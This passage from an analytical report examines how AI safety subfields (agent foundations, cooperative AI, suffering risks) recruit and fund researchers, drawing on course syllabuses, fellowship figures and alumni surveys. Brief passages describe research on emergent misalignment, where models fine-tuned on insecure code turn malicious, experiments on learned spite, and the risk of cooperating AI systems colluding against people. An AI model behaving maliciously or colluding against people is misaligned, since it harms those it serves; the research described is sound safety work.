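| Demski's AI Safety Camp project, 2025 | No figure | 4 | Two co-authors |
| Agent Foundations conference, 2026 | No figure | About 35 | No figure |
| AFFINE seminar, 2026 | "Influx", no figure | 30 | Participants' ratings |
| MATS, summer 2026, all subjects | About 2,200 | About 120 | No separate figure for theory |

A lack of applicants does not seem to be the main constraint. AFFINE received so many applications that it opened an online version, without the mentored projects, for people it could not house. According to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, it also extended its deadline to 22 March, which could mean that good applications were slow to arrive. At MATS, about 18 people applied for each place. Theory was one of five tracks that summer, and MATS did not say how many people chose it.

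The number of *suitable* applicants may still be small, since MIRI remarked in 2018 that engineers were easier to find. Mathematicians can also be a poor fit for the larger programmes. In MATS's empirical track, the score that decided which candidates advanced gave half its weight to research skills and 35% to technical execution, made up of 28% for software and machine learning engineering and 7% for mathematics. Someone strong in logic and weak in programming would do better to apply for theory, where there are fewer mentors.

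AFFINE's organisers built the seminar around peer teaching partly because they think good mentors are scarce. The seminar had 30 participants, and the organisers thanked 19 mentors, some of whom only visited or gave a remote talk. Rapoport, one of the four people Demski had mentored in spring 2025, was among the mentors in AFFINE's announcement a year later. This could mean that people learn the subject quickly, but it is also what one would expect in a field with hardly anyone to teach it. The closure of MIRI's team made the shortage worse, at least for a while, because people applying for grants have less time to teach.

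Salaries look like the tightest limit on recruitment. The 30 people at AFFINE each had a month, which is longer than MIRI's summer fellows had in 2018, so the subfield's capacity to train newcomers has roughly recovered. But it lacks MIRI's ability to offer the best of them a job afterwards. If one in ten of AFFINE's participants wanted to continue and was good enough, there would be three new researchers a year. That is more than agent foundations needs to replace the people who leave groups as small as Dovetail and CORAL, but somebody would still have to pay them.

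The organisers budgeted about $180,000 for the seminar, or $6,000 per participant, and about $1.6 million for a full fellowship programme to follow it. They found the money for the seminar, but in mid-2026 they were still hoping to start the fellowship. AFFINE was then asking donors to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they planned the next event, due in January.

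If funding for salaries limits how many people can work on agent foundations, restoring a week on the subject to an introductory course would at first only add applicants for the existing jobs. Over a longer period it could also lead to more jobs, because funders and founders were once newcomers too, and someone who has never encountered the subject is unlikely to create a job in it.

### Decision theory's separate entrances

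Philosophers had argued over Newcomb's problem for decades before alignment researchers took it up, and a student can write a doctoral thesis on it without hearing of AI safety. Decision theory therefore has a supply of trained people that agent foundations as a whole lacks. Only some of them apply the subject to machines, and most of those who have done so arrived through MIRI or their own academic field.

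No introductory alignment course existed in 2018. MIRI's list of decision theory write-ups for that year names Demski, Garrabrant, Appel and Alex Mennen as authors. Appel was a summer intern and contractor that year and Mennen was a summer intern, so two of the four in this small sample came in through the internship. Appel went on to develop infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy.

Garrabrant thought the most important public result of that year was "Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling". It changes the game that Critch had studied, in which programs can read each other's source code, so that a program loses some of its payoff if it models the other. The change matters because a real AI system would have to spend computing time to model a rival, and might decide that the knowledge wasn't worth the time.

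Contact with academics also went in the other direction. Soares wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus", the optional reading of 2022, with the philosopher Levinstein. In 2018 MIRI presented logical induction at a joint workshop on economic theory. People who enter by these paths rarely need a beginners' course on AI risk to learn about Newcomb's problem, but they might need one to learn why someone would want a machine to solve it.

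The BlueDot course had two readings on decision theory and is unlikely to have drawn as many people into the subject as MIRI's internships did. Anyone who took up decision theory because of the 2023 reading would only now be reaching a research post, and there seems to be no published account of such a person. If the field has lost recruits since 2021, the end of MIRI's internships is a much more likely cause than the BlueDot syllabus.

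Language models have created another way to enter the field. Researchers have written a set of test questions on Newcomb-like problems, and a beginner can run a test of this kind in an afternoon. Newcomb's problem and the lesion case are enough to distinguish the main theories (causal, evidential and functional decision theory), because each implies a different pair of answers.

The tester can also vary the predictor's accuracy. At exactly 50%, all three theories recommend taking both boxes, because the prediction is no better than a coin toss. At 50.1%, which is past the break-even point, an evidential reasoner takes only box B. A model that reasons evidentially should therefore change its answer between those two figures, while one that reasons causally should take both boxes at any accuracy. If the answer depends on whether the story features boxes or job interviews, the model probably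 has no settled view. The tester also has to disguise the story, because Newcomb's problem is so famous that a model may simply repeat an essay about it.

Work like this avoids the obstacle that kept theory out of 20-hour projects, because it doesn't require Löb's theorem and always yields a result. Determining which answer is right still requires philosophical argument. One such argument, which Demski counted as a fairly large result in 2020, is meant to show that causal reasoners will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose them money. The tests may bring more people to the subject without adding many who can advance it. Most of these newcomers would also be counted as specialists in evaluating language models.

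### The case that agent foundations shrank on its merits

Sceptics can make a good case that newcomers had reasons unrelated to course syllabuses for choosing interpretability over agent foundations. MIRI had some of the ablest people in the subfield and worked on it for about ten years, then gave up despite having the money to continue. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, had long had strong reservations about the research. If the people who knew agent foundations best and the people who paid for it both had doubts, newcomers who chose interpretability may have made the better choice.

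MIRI's own scores partly support the sceptics. Garrabrant, who led the work, forecast how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018 on each part of embedded agency, then scored the results. On this scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest.

- Decision theory had a forecast of 3 and scored 2.
- Embedded world-models, which is about how an agent can model a world larger than itself, had a forecast of 3 and scored 1.
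- Robust delegation, which is about building a more capable successor or helper that keeps one's goals, had a forecast of 2 and scored 1.
- Subsystem alignment, which is about stopping the parts of an agent from working against the whole, had a forecast of 2 and scored 2.

Only subsystem alignment met its forecast, mainly because of Hubinger's paper, which was the part of the year's output closest to machine learning. Garrabrant had reason to be generous, which makes the low marks more credible. MIRI did warn that it had kept more of its research private than expected, so the marks understate what it did. But unpublished work does little to persuade people who are choosing a career. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader was still asking for a list of outputs and budgets from recent years.

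Newcomers who avoided agent foundations were probably not following MIRI's judgement. MIRI's leaders gave up on finishing that work in time, but in 2020 MIRI was just as pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and said that its next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. Anyone who avoided agent foundations because they trusted MIRI should, for consistency, have avoided most empirical alignment research too, but newcomers chose that research instead.

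The reply also depends on how much time is left. One reader of the closure announcement asked why an organisation that wants a global halt to advanced AI would drop research that a halt would leave time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it did more good than harm. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use a pause to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. Someone who finds that plan less realistic than another decade of mathematics has reason to value agent foundations more than MIRI does.

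AFFINE's organisers don't think a lack of results counts for much. They argue that in an unsettled field, people can produce something presentable within months only by accepting someone's framing of the problem too early, and that funders reward those who do. They also expect AI to take over well-defined research first. Demski told them that Claude Opus 4.8 let him keep making progress in a way that was new to him. If models can do the proofs, the scarce skill is deciding what to prove, which training in agent foundations is supposed to develop.

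This argument could equally be used to defend any unproductive field, particularly one whose supporters say they cannot measure success. But it does have a testable implication, which is that theorists with access to much better models should now be able to turn vague ideas into definitions faster than MIRI did in 2018. Demski's main hope is condensation, Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts. He thinks it might soon let researchers define agency, or an AI's willingness to accept correction, in terms that still apply when the AI changes how it represents the world. The sceptics will have been wrong about the field's merits if researchers can apply such definitions to a real model within a few years. If they can't, even with better models to help them, MIRI's decision will look better than it did to the people who lost their posts.

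## Cooperative AI and suffering risks: subfields with their own courses

MIRI closed its agent foundations team three months after BlueDot dropped the subject, so the effect of the syllabus change on that subfield can't be separated from the effect of losing an employer. Cooperative AI and suffering risks make a useful comparison because BlueDot's alignment course no longer teaches them, but specialist organisations do, and their annual reviews describe who entered each field, who funded it and who left.

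The two subfields are related through the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity whose purpose is to reduce s-risks. Clifton wrote the cooperative AI agenda there, and CLR staff helped build the main institutions of cooperative AI.

### Where cooperative AI got its money

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues named the field in 2020. In 2021, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a new nonprofit that staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised on grants, committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation. It also gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Vincent Conitzer leads. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, three of its staff formed the team that set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a CLR summer fellow that year, joined them and now directs the foundation's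 research.

CLR budgeted 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or about $3.1 million a year. The commitment to the foundation was therefore worth nearly five years of CLR's spending at that rate.

Eight of the eleven people McAleese counts in multi-agent alignment are in Conitzer's group. Conitzer was an established game theorist who would have had doctoral students without the grant, so it did not create all eight posts. Still, none of the eleven depends on an introductory course for a salary.

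The foundation also makes research grants. One helped pay for experiments on spite at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). CLR's researchers trained models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself, so a model might learn to value hurting the opponent, even in situations where both sides could gain.

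### The foundation's course and summer schools

The foundation first put its curriculum on BlueDot's platform, with a notice that the Cooperative AI Foundation was still developing the content. It included optional background sessions on game theory, on machine learning, and on AI safety, ethics and governance. The foundation now runs the course from its own website, with eight units:

1. "What is Cooperative AI?" explains why aligning each system may not make a group of them safe.
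2. "Game Theory and Mixed-Motive Settings" is about situations in which the parties' interests conflict only in part.
3. "Large and Complex Systems of Agents" moves from pairs of agents to large numbers of them.
4. "Cooperative Agents" includes opponent shaping, in which an agent acts so as to influence what another agent learns.
5. "Cooperative Infrastructure" turns from the agents to the systems around them.
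6. "AI for Human Cooperation" is about helping people deliberate and plan together.
7. "Back-Fire Risks" covers ways in which the research could do harm.
8. "Prioritisation" helps participants choose a problem and find the laboratories that work on it.

Participants spend 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week on the course, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone working in the field, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Over eight weeks that is 36 to 44 hours, more than the 30 hours of BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course. BlueDot's 2022 syllabus gave the subject 25 minutes of required reading. The foundation's opening unit, *What is Cooperative AI?*, requires an hour and 35 minutes of preparation, while its *AI for Human Cooperation* requires three and a half hours.

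The foundation expects little prior knowledge, though participants should be comfortable with academic papers. Earlier participants included a journalist, a software engineer, and academics in economics and computer science. Some of them would probably never have applied for a course on aligning neural networks, so the foundation's course both replaces the week that BlueDot dropped and brings in people from other fields.

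The foundation's annual summer school lasts five days. The 2024 school, in Santa Cruz, California, was meant to give students and early-career professionals a firm grounding in the field, according to reddington's *Apply to the Cooperative AI Summer School!* (2024). It opened three months after BlueDot dropped its last reading on cooperative AI. The 2025 school, near London, had the same aim, and Tilli's *Applications Open for the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025!* (2025) also invited sociologists and economists. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan spoke at the 2025 school. CLR's grant fund had paid for game theory research under him there in 2021.

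In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation changed the audience to people already working in cooperative AI or studying it, and asked applicants for a recent piece of writing on the subject, according to its *Cooperative AI Events* page. It sent people who had nothing to submit to the online course, and those who did well there could ask for an invitation to apply. The fee, which included the hotel, was £275 for students and £550 for professionals, and the foundation waived it for people without an employer or university to pay it.

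Forty-five people attended the 2026 summer school in Toronto, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). Filling 45 places with people who already have work to show requires a larger existing field than filling a course that teaches the basics. But attendance overstates the number of researchers, because some participants were students and some will go on to other subjects.

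### Teaching, money or AI agents

The donor's money seems to explain the institutions. It paid for the foundation and the laboratory in 2021, before the summer schools described above. Without it, there would probably have been no 40-hour course, and Conitzer's laboratory would have been smaller.

Teaching has had less time to have an effect. Someone who discovered the field at the 2024 school might only now be looking for a research post, so its graduates could hardly have raised McAleese's 2025 count. The growth up to 2025 is therefore not evidence that the course and the school matter, though they may turn out to matter a great deal.

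Once AI agents began dealing with one another, the field had something to test. CLR's work shows this change. In 2021 its researchers published a paper on normative disagreement, in which two agents who both want a fair deal can fail to reach one because they have different ideas of fairness. In 2022 they began developing ways to measure how language models behave when a situation calls for cooperation, and in 2023 they helped develop Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy, and used it to compare several models. They had planned to explore language models before ChatGPT came out, but the chatbot boom gave them much better models to experiment on.

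Two speakers at the 2026 school discussed experiments with such systems. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto described how language model agents behave in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that research should move beyond perfectly rational opponents to agents that model one another. Another speaker, the law professor Noam Kolt, studies how AI systems might follow the law. People like these came to the subject from their own disciplines, and many more would probably have done so without any foundation, because companies are now deploying agents for customers with competing interests.

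The school's winning project was still largely theoretical. Its four-person team studied whether changing what two bargaining agents know about each other could make both better off. One member, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had been a summer fellow at CLR in 2022, so a programme on s-risks helped train someone now working on cooperative AI.

Funding probably created the posts and the courses, and interest in AI agents probably drew most of the new researchers since 2023. If so, cooperative AI would perhaps have grown only a little faster if BlueDot had kept its 25 minutes of reading.

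### The Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020 to 2026

The suffering-risk subfield grew before any introductory alignment course existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk began as a Swiss student group. According to its *Transparency* page, it had no expenses in 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and spent $28,422 in 2014. By the end of 2021 it had the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) trains researchers mainly through a paid summer fellowship, in which people early in their careers spend about two months on a project with a supervisor. Most of the researchers it hired over the past four years had been fellows, according to its *Summer Research Fellowship* page. Its *Team* page lists 65 fellows over seven years, and the table shows the yearly numbers alongside the main events at CLR.

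| Year | Summer fellows | Other events at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | First summer fellowship |
| 2021 | 14 | Two introductory seminars with about 15 participants each; three fellows join the staff |
| 2022 | 9 | Two introductory fellowships with seven participants each; CLR cuts its 2023 budget by 30% |
| 2023 | 10 | Three staff leave and two join |
| 2024 | 10 | Introductory fellowship returns, then gives way to a four-week Foundations Course |
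| 2025 | 4 | The executive director steps down and the research director leaves |
| 2026 | 8 | Nine staff and four research affiliates; new course on bargaining |

CLR took fewer fellows in 2025, four in all, despite a record number of applications. It wanted good mentoring and a high standard for hiring, and was looking mainly for people seriously considering a move into s-risk research. Its staff had already been surprised by the number of good applications in 2023. A reader pointed this out under a review of that year by Clifton, then CLR's executive director, and asked whether a lack of talent was really the main constraint. Clifton replied that talent and funding both were.

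According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), the Center on Long-Term Risk cut its planned budget for 2023 after a sudden funding shortfall in 2022, and staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. The people who ran its programmes for newcomers left in 2023, and it could not replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. After more departures, it put little effort into recruitment in 2025.

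Some former fellows moved elsewhere. Mia Taylor, a 2022 fellow, joined the staff and became interim research director in early 2025, then left in August for Forethought, another research organisation. Daniel Tan, a 2025 fellow whom CLR hired, has been on leave since May 2026 to work with another alignment team. Only two of the six researchers now on CLR's staff, DiGiovanni and Niels Warncke, appear on its lists of fellows. The fellowship evidently produces researchers, but CLR does not keep all of those it hires.

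### A change of subject

In 2022 most of CLR's research was about preventing conflict between AI systems. By 2026 four of its six researchers were doing experiments on current language models, and six of its eight summer fellows were working on "model personas", the characters a model takes on during training.

The starting point was emergent misalignment. Researchers including Warncke trained a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found that it became malicious in unrelated conversations. People who study s-risks worry more about such a model than about an ordinary alignment failure, because a system that is indifferent to people might kill them, but a malicious one might aim to make them suffer. CLR's researchers then led work on inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The model connects the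 behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on the work on emergent misalignment, but CLR's 2022 series of posts on when technical work can prevent conflict between AI systems drew little response. The s-risk researchers found a larger audience once they studied a question that other alignment researchers were also asking. But a fellow who spends a summer on model personas learns skills that any AI company's safety team would want, and can easily leave the subfield.

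The rest of CLR's research is about safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the way two parties bargain that leave neither worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The best-known kind, a surrogate goal, is a defence against extortion. Suppose an extortionist demands $10 from an AI system and threatens damage that would cost the system's owner $100. The system pays 60% of the time, and the extortionist carries out the threat whenever the system refuses. The owner's expected loss is 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $100 = $46.

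Suppose the owner makes the system weigh the loss of a worthless marble as heavily as the real damage, and the extortionist threatens the marble instead. The system pays as often as before, so the extortionist still collects $6 on average. When the system refuses, the extortionist smashes only the marble, so the owner's expected loss falls from $46 to $6.

The arrangement works only if the extortionist believes the system will treat a threat to the marble as seriously as the real threat. An AI system could also rule out the arrangement by committing too early to some other way of bargaining, and CLR has begun testing whether current models would make such commitments.

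Few people can work on these questions, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes very limited capacity as the bottleneck. The Center therefore created a four-week online course for August 2026, with five to seven hours of work a week and an optional paid project afterwards. It hoped to attract people from cooperative AI and agent foundations and planned to hire for the same research, linking teaching to jobs as MIRI's internships once did.

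### The Center for Reducing Suffering

CLR's introductory courses cover only the risks it considers most pressing. Faville's *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* (2024) recommends the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organisation, for a broader view and BlueDot for extinction risks. CRS wanted its first online fellowship to prepare people for CLR's, and staff have also moved from CRS to CLR. After the departures of 2023, CLR hired Winston Oswald-Drummond, who had done similar work at CRS, to run its programmes for newcomers.

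In December 2025, CRS opened applications for its second six-week fellowship, which began in February 2026 (Roy-Stang, 2025, *Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) S-Risk Introductory Fellowship applications are open!*). In July CRS started another six-week course, on the ethics behind its work, with 50 to 60 places. That is more than either of CLR's introductory programmes had in 2021 and 2022, so the number of places to study these ideas has probably grown since then, even as CLR's staff has shrunk.

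The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics* takes three and a half to four and a half hours a week. Participants begin with the case for giving priority to intense suffering and then consider whether happiness can outweigh it. In the third week they discuss objections, and whether people neglect the view because of good arguments or bias. The fifth week covers large-scale risks, priorities and uncertainty. Some graduates may go on to study AI, but the course could equally lead them to work on farm animals or global health.

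### Why a general course might avoid s-risks

BlueDot never explained why it left s-risks out, but the most obvious of several possible reasons is the subject's connection to a particular ethical view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's primary ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and its *About us* page sets out the view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. A course for people of every outlook might reasonably avoid a topic whose importance depends on accepting that view.

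The choice between working on s-risks and on extinction can depend heavily on moral views. If extinction is 100 times as likely as the worst s-risks and equally hard to prevent, work on s-risks is the better choice only for someone who thinks those outcomes are more than 100 times as bad as extinction. A person who gives special weight to suffering may easily accept that ratio. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally would need to think that the worst futures contain an enormous amount of suffering compared with the happiness that extinction would prevent.

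CLR answers that people can care about s-risks without a suffering-focused ethic, for instance because they doubt that the future will be good enough to make preventing extinction the priority, or because so few people work on s-risks. It also argues that preventing conflict between AI systems is useful whatever one's values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left CLR for OpenAI, called such work a high priority "almost regardless of your values". Soares of MIRI thought that CLR spent effort on obvious dead ends, but was glad that somebody was doing the work.

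Taylor's departure is some evidence against the first answer. She left mainly because her ethics differed from CLR's, and Taylor's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) adds that she does not hold a suffering-focused view. She expected to do more good on other priorities. People who don't share suffering-focused ethics can therefore enter the subfield and even lead its research, but they may have less reason to stay. CRS teaches these ethics openly, so it may attract fewer people but keep a larger share of them.

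A simpler reason to leave the subject out is that it can distress participants. Extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about for two hours, and a facilitator on a video call with eight strangers can do little for someone who takes it badly. People who apply for a specialist course have chosen the subject and have some idea of what to expect. This is a reason to teach s-risks separately, but a general course could still mention them in a paragraph and say where to learn more.

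CLR has left much of its research unpublished because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. Such attention could help extortionists, for example, by showing them which outcomes others fear most. CLR's researchers have also studied whether models behave worse when their training text describes bad behaviour. If they do, a detailed public account of how a cruel AI would act might help to produce one.

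Around 2019 CLR also worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on guidelines for talking about very large stakes. People focused on s-risks would take care when expressing pessimism about the long-term future, by stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation or keeping to practical questions. In return, others concerned with the long-term future would make room for the beliefs and priorities of those who worry about s-risks. CLR later extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022.

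These precautions limited the subfield's recruitment. In 2022 CLR's staff spoke individually with more than 150 people and thought that five to ten of them might become really valuable contributors. They described the community's growth as modest and expected it to stay slow without some form of mass outreach, but wrote that their care in communicating limited how they could reach people. A general course could have given them a large audience only by giving up some of that care, so the absence of s-risks from BlueDot's syllabus was at least partly in line with what the subfield's own researchers wanted.

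Cooperative AI has a similar problem, since an AI system that is good at cooperating is also good at colluding with other systems against people. The foundation handles this by teaching a whole unit on how the research could backfire. This is safer because the harmful uses of cooperation, such as cartels, are fairly familiar.

Course designers may also have avoided s-risks because they had few actions to recommend. At the end of 2021, CLR's staff judged that their best ideas for reducing s-risks either were indirect, such as doing more research, or carried too much risk of making things worse. Designers who want each week to end with something participants can do would find little to use. CLR now has experiments that beginners can join. In the first half of 2026, it led three projects with 15 participants through SPAR, an outside mentoring programme, all on how language models generalise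 from their training.

### The two cases side by side

BlueDot left both subfields out, and only cooperative AI seems to have grown. McAleese's count of multi-agent researchers rose slightly between 2023 and 2025, and the foundation now has a 40-hour course and a school for people already in the field. CLR went from the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff at the end of 2021 to nine people in 2026. Being left out of an introductory course therefore does not seem to be enough to shrink a subfield.

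These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. One new company, Softmax, accounts for the whole rise in the multi-agent count. CLR is only one of the organisations working on s-risks, and its count of nine staff excludes four research affiliates who work independently on related topics. Some people left s-risks for cooperative AI, so part of one subfield's growth came from the other. Hammond, Sauerberg and the three staff who set up the foundation all had ties to CLR.

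BlueDot hosted the foundation's curriculum and described cooperative AI on its page of omitted topics, but did neither for s-risks. Someone who thinks omissions matter could therefore argue that BlueDot only partly omitted cooperative AI. This exposure may have brought the foundation some participants, but probably not many, since few people on the course opened optional material.

Comparing CLR with agent foundations is more useful. CLR's staff fell by a third, but the BlueDot course never covered s-risks, so changes to its syllabus can't explain the fall. Funding, departures and a deliberate decision to take fewer fellows can. Since a small subfield can shrink that much for reasons unrelated to course design, a similar fall in agent foundations would be weak evidence about the effect of the 2024 redesign.

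CLR's record also gives the clearest evidence that small subfields are not always short of applicants. It took the fewest fellows in the year it had the most applications. A week on s-risks in the BlueDot course would have brought more applicants for the four places. It might have improved the quality of the fellows or brought in someone who later gave money, but it would not have funded a fifth place.

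Agent foundations resembles s-risks more than cooperative AI in this respect. More people want to learn the subject than there are salaries for, and no donor has made it a commitment like the $15 million that started the Cooperative AI Foundation. That sum would pay for more than 80 month-long seminars at the $180,000 that AFFINE's organisers budgeted for theirs.

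## What alumni records and surveys show

Following a course's alumni is the most direct way to learn whether it changes what people work on. BlueDot seems to have published such a follow-up only once, for the cohort that began in January 2022. That cohort took Ngo's late-2021 syllabus, which included about an hour of required reading on MIRI's agenda.

### The 2022 cohort

The organisers admitted 342 people from 450 applications. Staff judged from CVs, LinkedIn profiles, and applicants' answers about their experience and career plans that 18 of those admitted (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched each person's online presence for work motivated by AI safety, and in January 2024 they surveyed all alumni. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, 36% of those admitted and 105 more than at the start.

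BlueDot divided the 105 into two groups. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and either planned to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 did next and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course, although its summary counts all 20. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting into the field. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner.

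The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £7,500 for each of the 20, which is cheap if BlueDot is right about them.

But the estimate depends on a judgement about what 20 people would otherwise have done, and BlueDot had no comparison group. ChatGPT came out in the same year, and some people with no career plans in January 2022 would probably have become interested in AI safety anyway. BlueDot also counted people differently at the start and end, using application materials for the first count and a wider search for the second. It did not publish a response rate for the survey.

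BlueDot has not reported what happened to the 108 people it turned down, who would have made an obvious comparison group. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes looking up a few applicants rejected from a later round and finding that some were seriously trying to enter AI safety or had already succeeded.

For the five subfields, the 85 matter more than the 20, because a syllabus can redirect someone who has settled on AI safety but not on a topic. After a week on embedded agency they might try Garrabrant's exercises, and after a week on interpretability they might start taking apart a small neural network. Either way, BlueDot would count them as a person whose career it had sped up. So a course could have a large effect on which subfields people join even if it has little effect on the size of the field.

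This argument fails if the 85 had already chosen their subfields. BlueDot did not publish the group's plans in that much detail, but later evidence from MATS suggests that committed newcomers are fairly flexible. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, each in a "stream" run by a particular mentor or team. Only 40 went to their first choice, and 24 went to a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Many applicants also applied to streams they had not initially marked as interesting. Some of these moves may have been within a subfield, such as from one interpretability mentor to another, but MATS does not say how many.

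The 2022 cohort should be the best test of whether required reading leads people into theoretical work, because no other version of the course that everyone followed gave MIRI's agenda so large a share. But the test needs a breakdown of the 123 by subfield, including agent foundations and cooperative AI, and BlueDot never published one.

Even that figure might not have been strong evidence by itself. By McAleese's estimates, agent foundations had 3.4% of the field's staff in 2023. If the 105 new entrants had chosen subfields in the same proportions, three or four would have gone into agent foundations. If the syllabus had doubled that to seven, the result would have been suggestive but not conclusive, because with 3.6 expected, seven or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Fifteen would have been hard to explain without the course.

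Nobody knows how many of the 342 read the theory, either. In 2022 the organisers had no record of who did the readings, and facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form.

### Later claims about placements

BlueDot's later figures cover more people in less detail. In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact reported more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, and included testimonials but no placement rate. The history on its website gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023, a total of 1,300, though BlueDot Impact may have counted differently in the two places. A placement rate is hard to interpret when the number of graduates is this uncertain.

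The same review estimated that more than 100 local groups were running their own courses from BlueDot's curricula. People in those groups would also have missed agent foundations if their organisers followed the 2024 version. BlueDot's alumni records do not include them, so the records would show only part of any effect the omission had.

In late 2026 BlueDot Impact advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". This is not comparable to the 36% from 2022, which covered two years and counted only AI safety work. The newer figure seems to include biosecurity and governance graduates. BlueDot says on a jobs site that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, all of which mostly hire people to work on current models. It is unclear whether BlueDot would count a graduate living on a small grant to study infra-Bayesianism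 as having an impactful role.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, criticised the 25% claim for having no definition, denominator or method. The audit checked what 17 training programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course at BlueDot, as writing that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual".

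MATS was one of the more open programmes. In its 2024 survey, 46% of the alumni of its first four rounds replied, and 78% of those 72 people were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently (MATS). The share among all alumni of those rounds would be 36% if no non-respondents were doing such research and 90% if all of them were. Thomas-Walters thought the most significant finding was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, since people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway.

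Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to have caused every placement. That is a reasonable goal for a fellowship, but it means that MATS's main influence could be on where people end up, and its alumni surveys contain little information about that. A second survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies and recorded publications, funding and type of employer, but MATS published no breakdown by research subject. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly its more successful alumni. Twenty-one of them credited a reference from their mentor, which would help most with employers who know the mentor's subfield.

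### What researchers think is promising

Surveys of researchers cover subfields more directly. In 2024 AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through a LessWrong post, and asked how promising they found various research directions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop) reports that respondents ranked evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical approaches lowest. They also predicted this ranking accurately when asked what their colleagues thought, so a newcomer who asked around would have heard much the same ranking.

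AE Studio recruited respondents through an open post, so the survey has no response rate. But much of agent foundations first appeared on LessWrong, so its readers are more likely than most to know the theory, and respondents still ranked it last. About 60% of respondents had been in the field for less than two years. They could not have picked up this view from BlueDot's redesigned course, which began only that March and whose graduates would hardly have become researchers yet. The survey is therefore some of the better evidence that interest in theory was already low when BlueDot dropped it.

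This evidence is not very specific, though, because the theoretical category included provably safe designs and work on AI systems that accept correction, so the low rating may not apply equally to agent foundations. The same researchers said that existing agendas did not cover the range of plausible approaches well and that the field was not on track to solve alignment. Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. AE Studio works on neglected approaches itself, so it has a stake in that explanation. Still, people can think a subject is neglected and prefer not to work on it, especially if they need a job.

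Newcomers seem to look for jobs first. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers 61 people who answered a survey about the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Most planned to seek a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two said they would seek funding. This is a problem for agent foundations, where even Demski had to piece together grants and donations after leaving MIRI. A participant who liked the subject but looked only at job advertisements would probably have ended up elsewhere.

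The same analysis includes an early 2021 survey in which AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, asked what information people were missing. The respondents were 27 academics and 38 people in industry. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and ideas for problems, while the people in industry were much more interested in jobs and internships. The samples are small, but if theorists come mostly from universities, a reading list may matter more for recruiting them than for recruiting engineers.

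There is less evidence about how people first hear of the field. About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted in March 2024 came through a recommendation, including 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Jones also found that applicants who came through LessWrong did unusually well. BlueDot accepted 63% of them, and 30% of those accepted produced a high-quality project. These participants were the most likely to have come across agent foundations already, so removing it from the course would affect them least.

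*How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with researchers about their routes into the field. All had studied STEM subjects, most often computer science or mathematics. The interviewers warn that the sample was not random and contains only people who succeeded. It also seems to have missed people who reach decision theory through a philosophy degree. None of these surveys reports which reading first drew someone to a particular subfield.

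### What fellowship applicants choose

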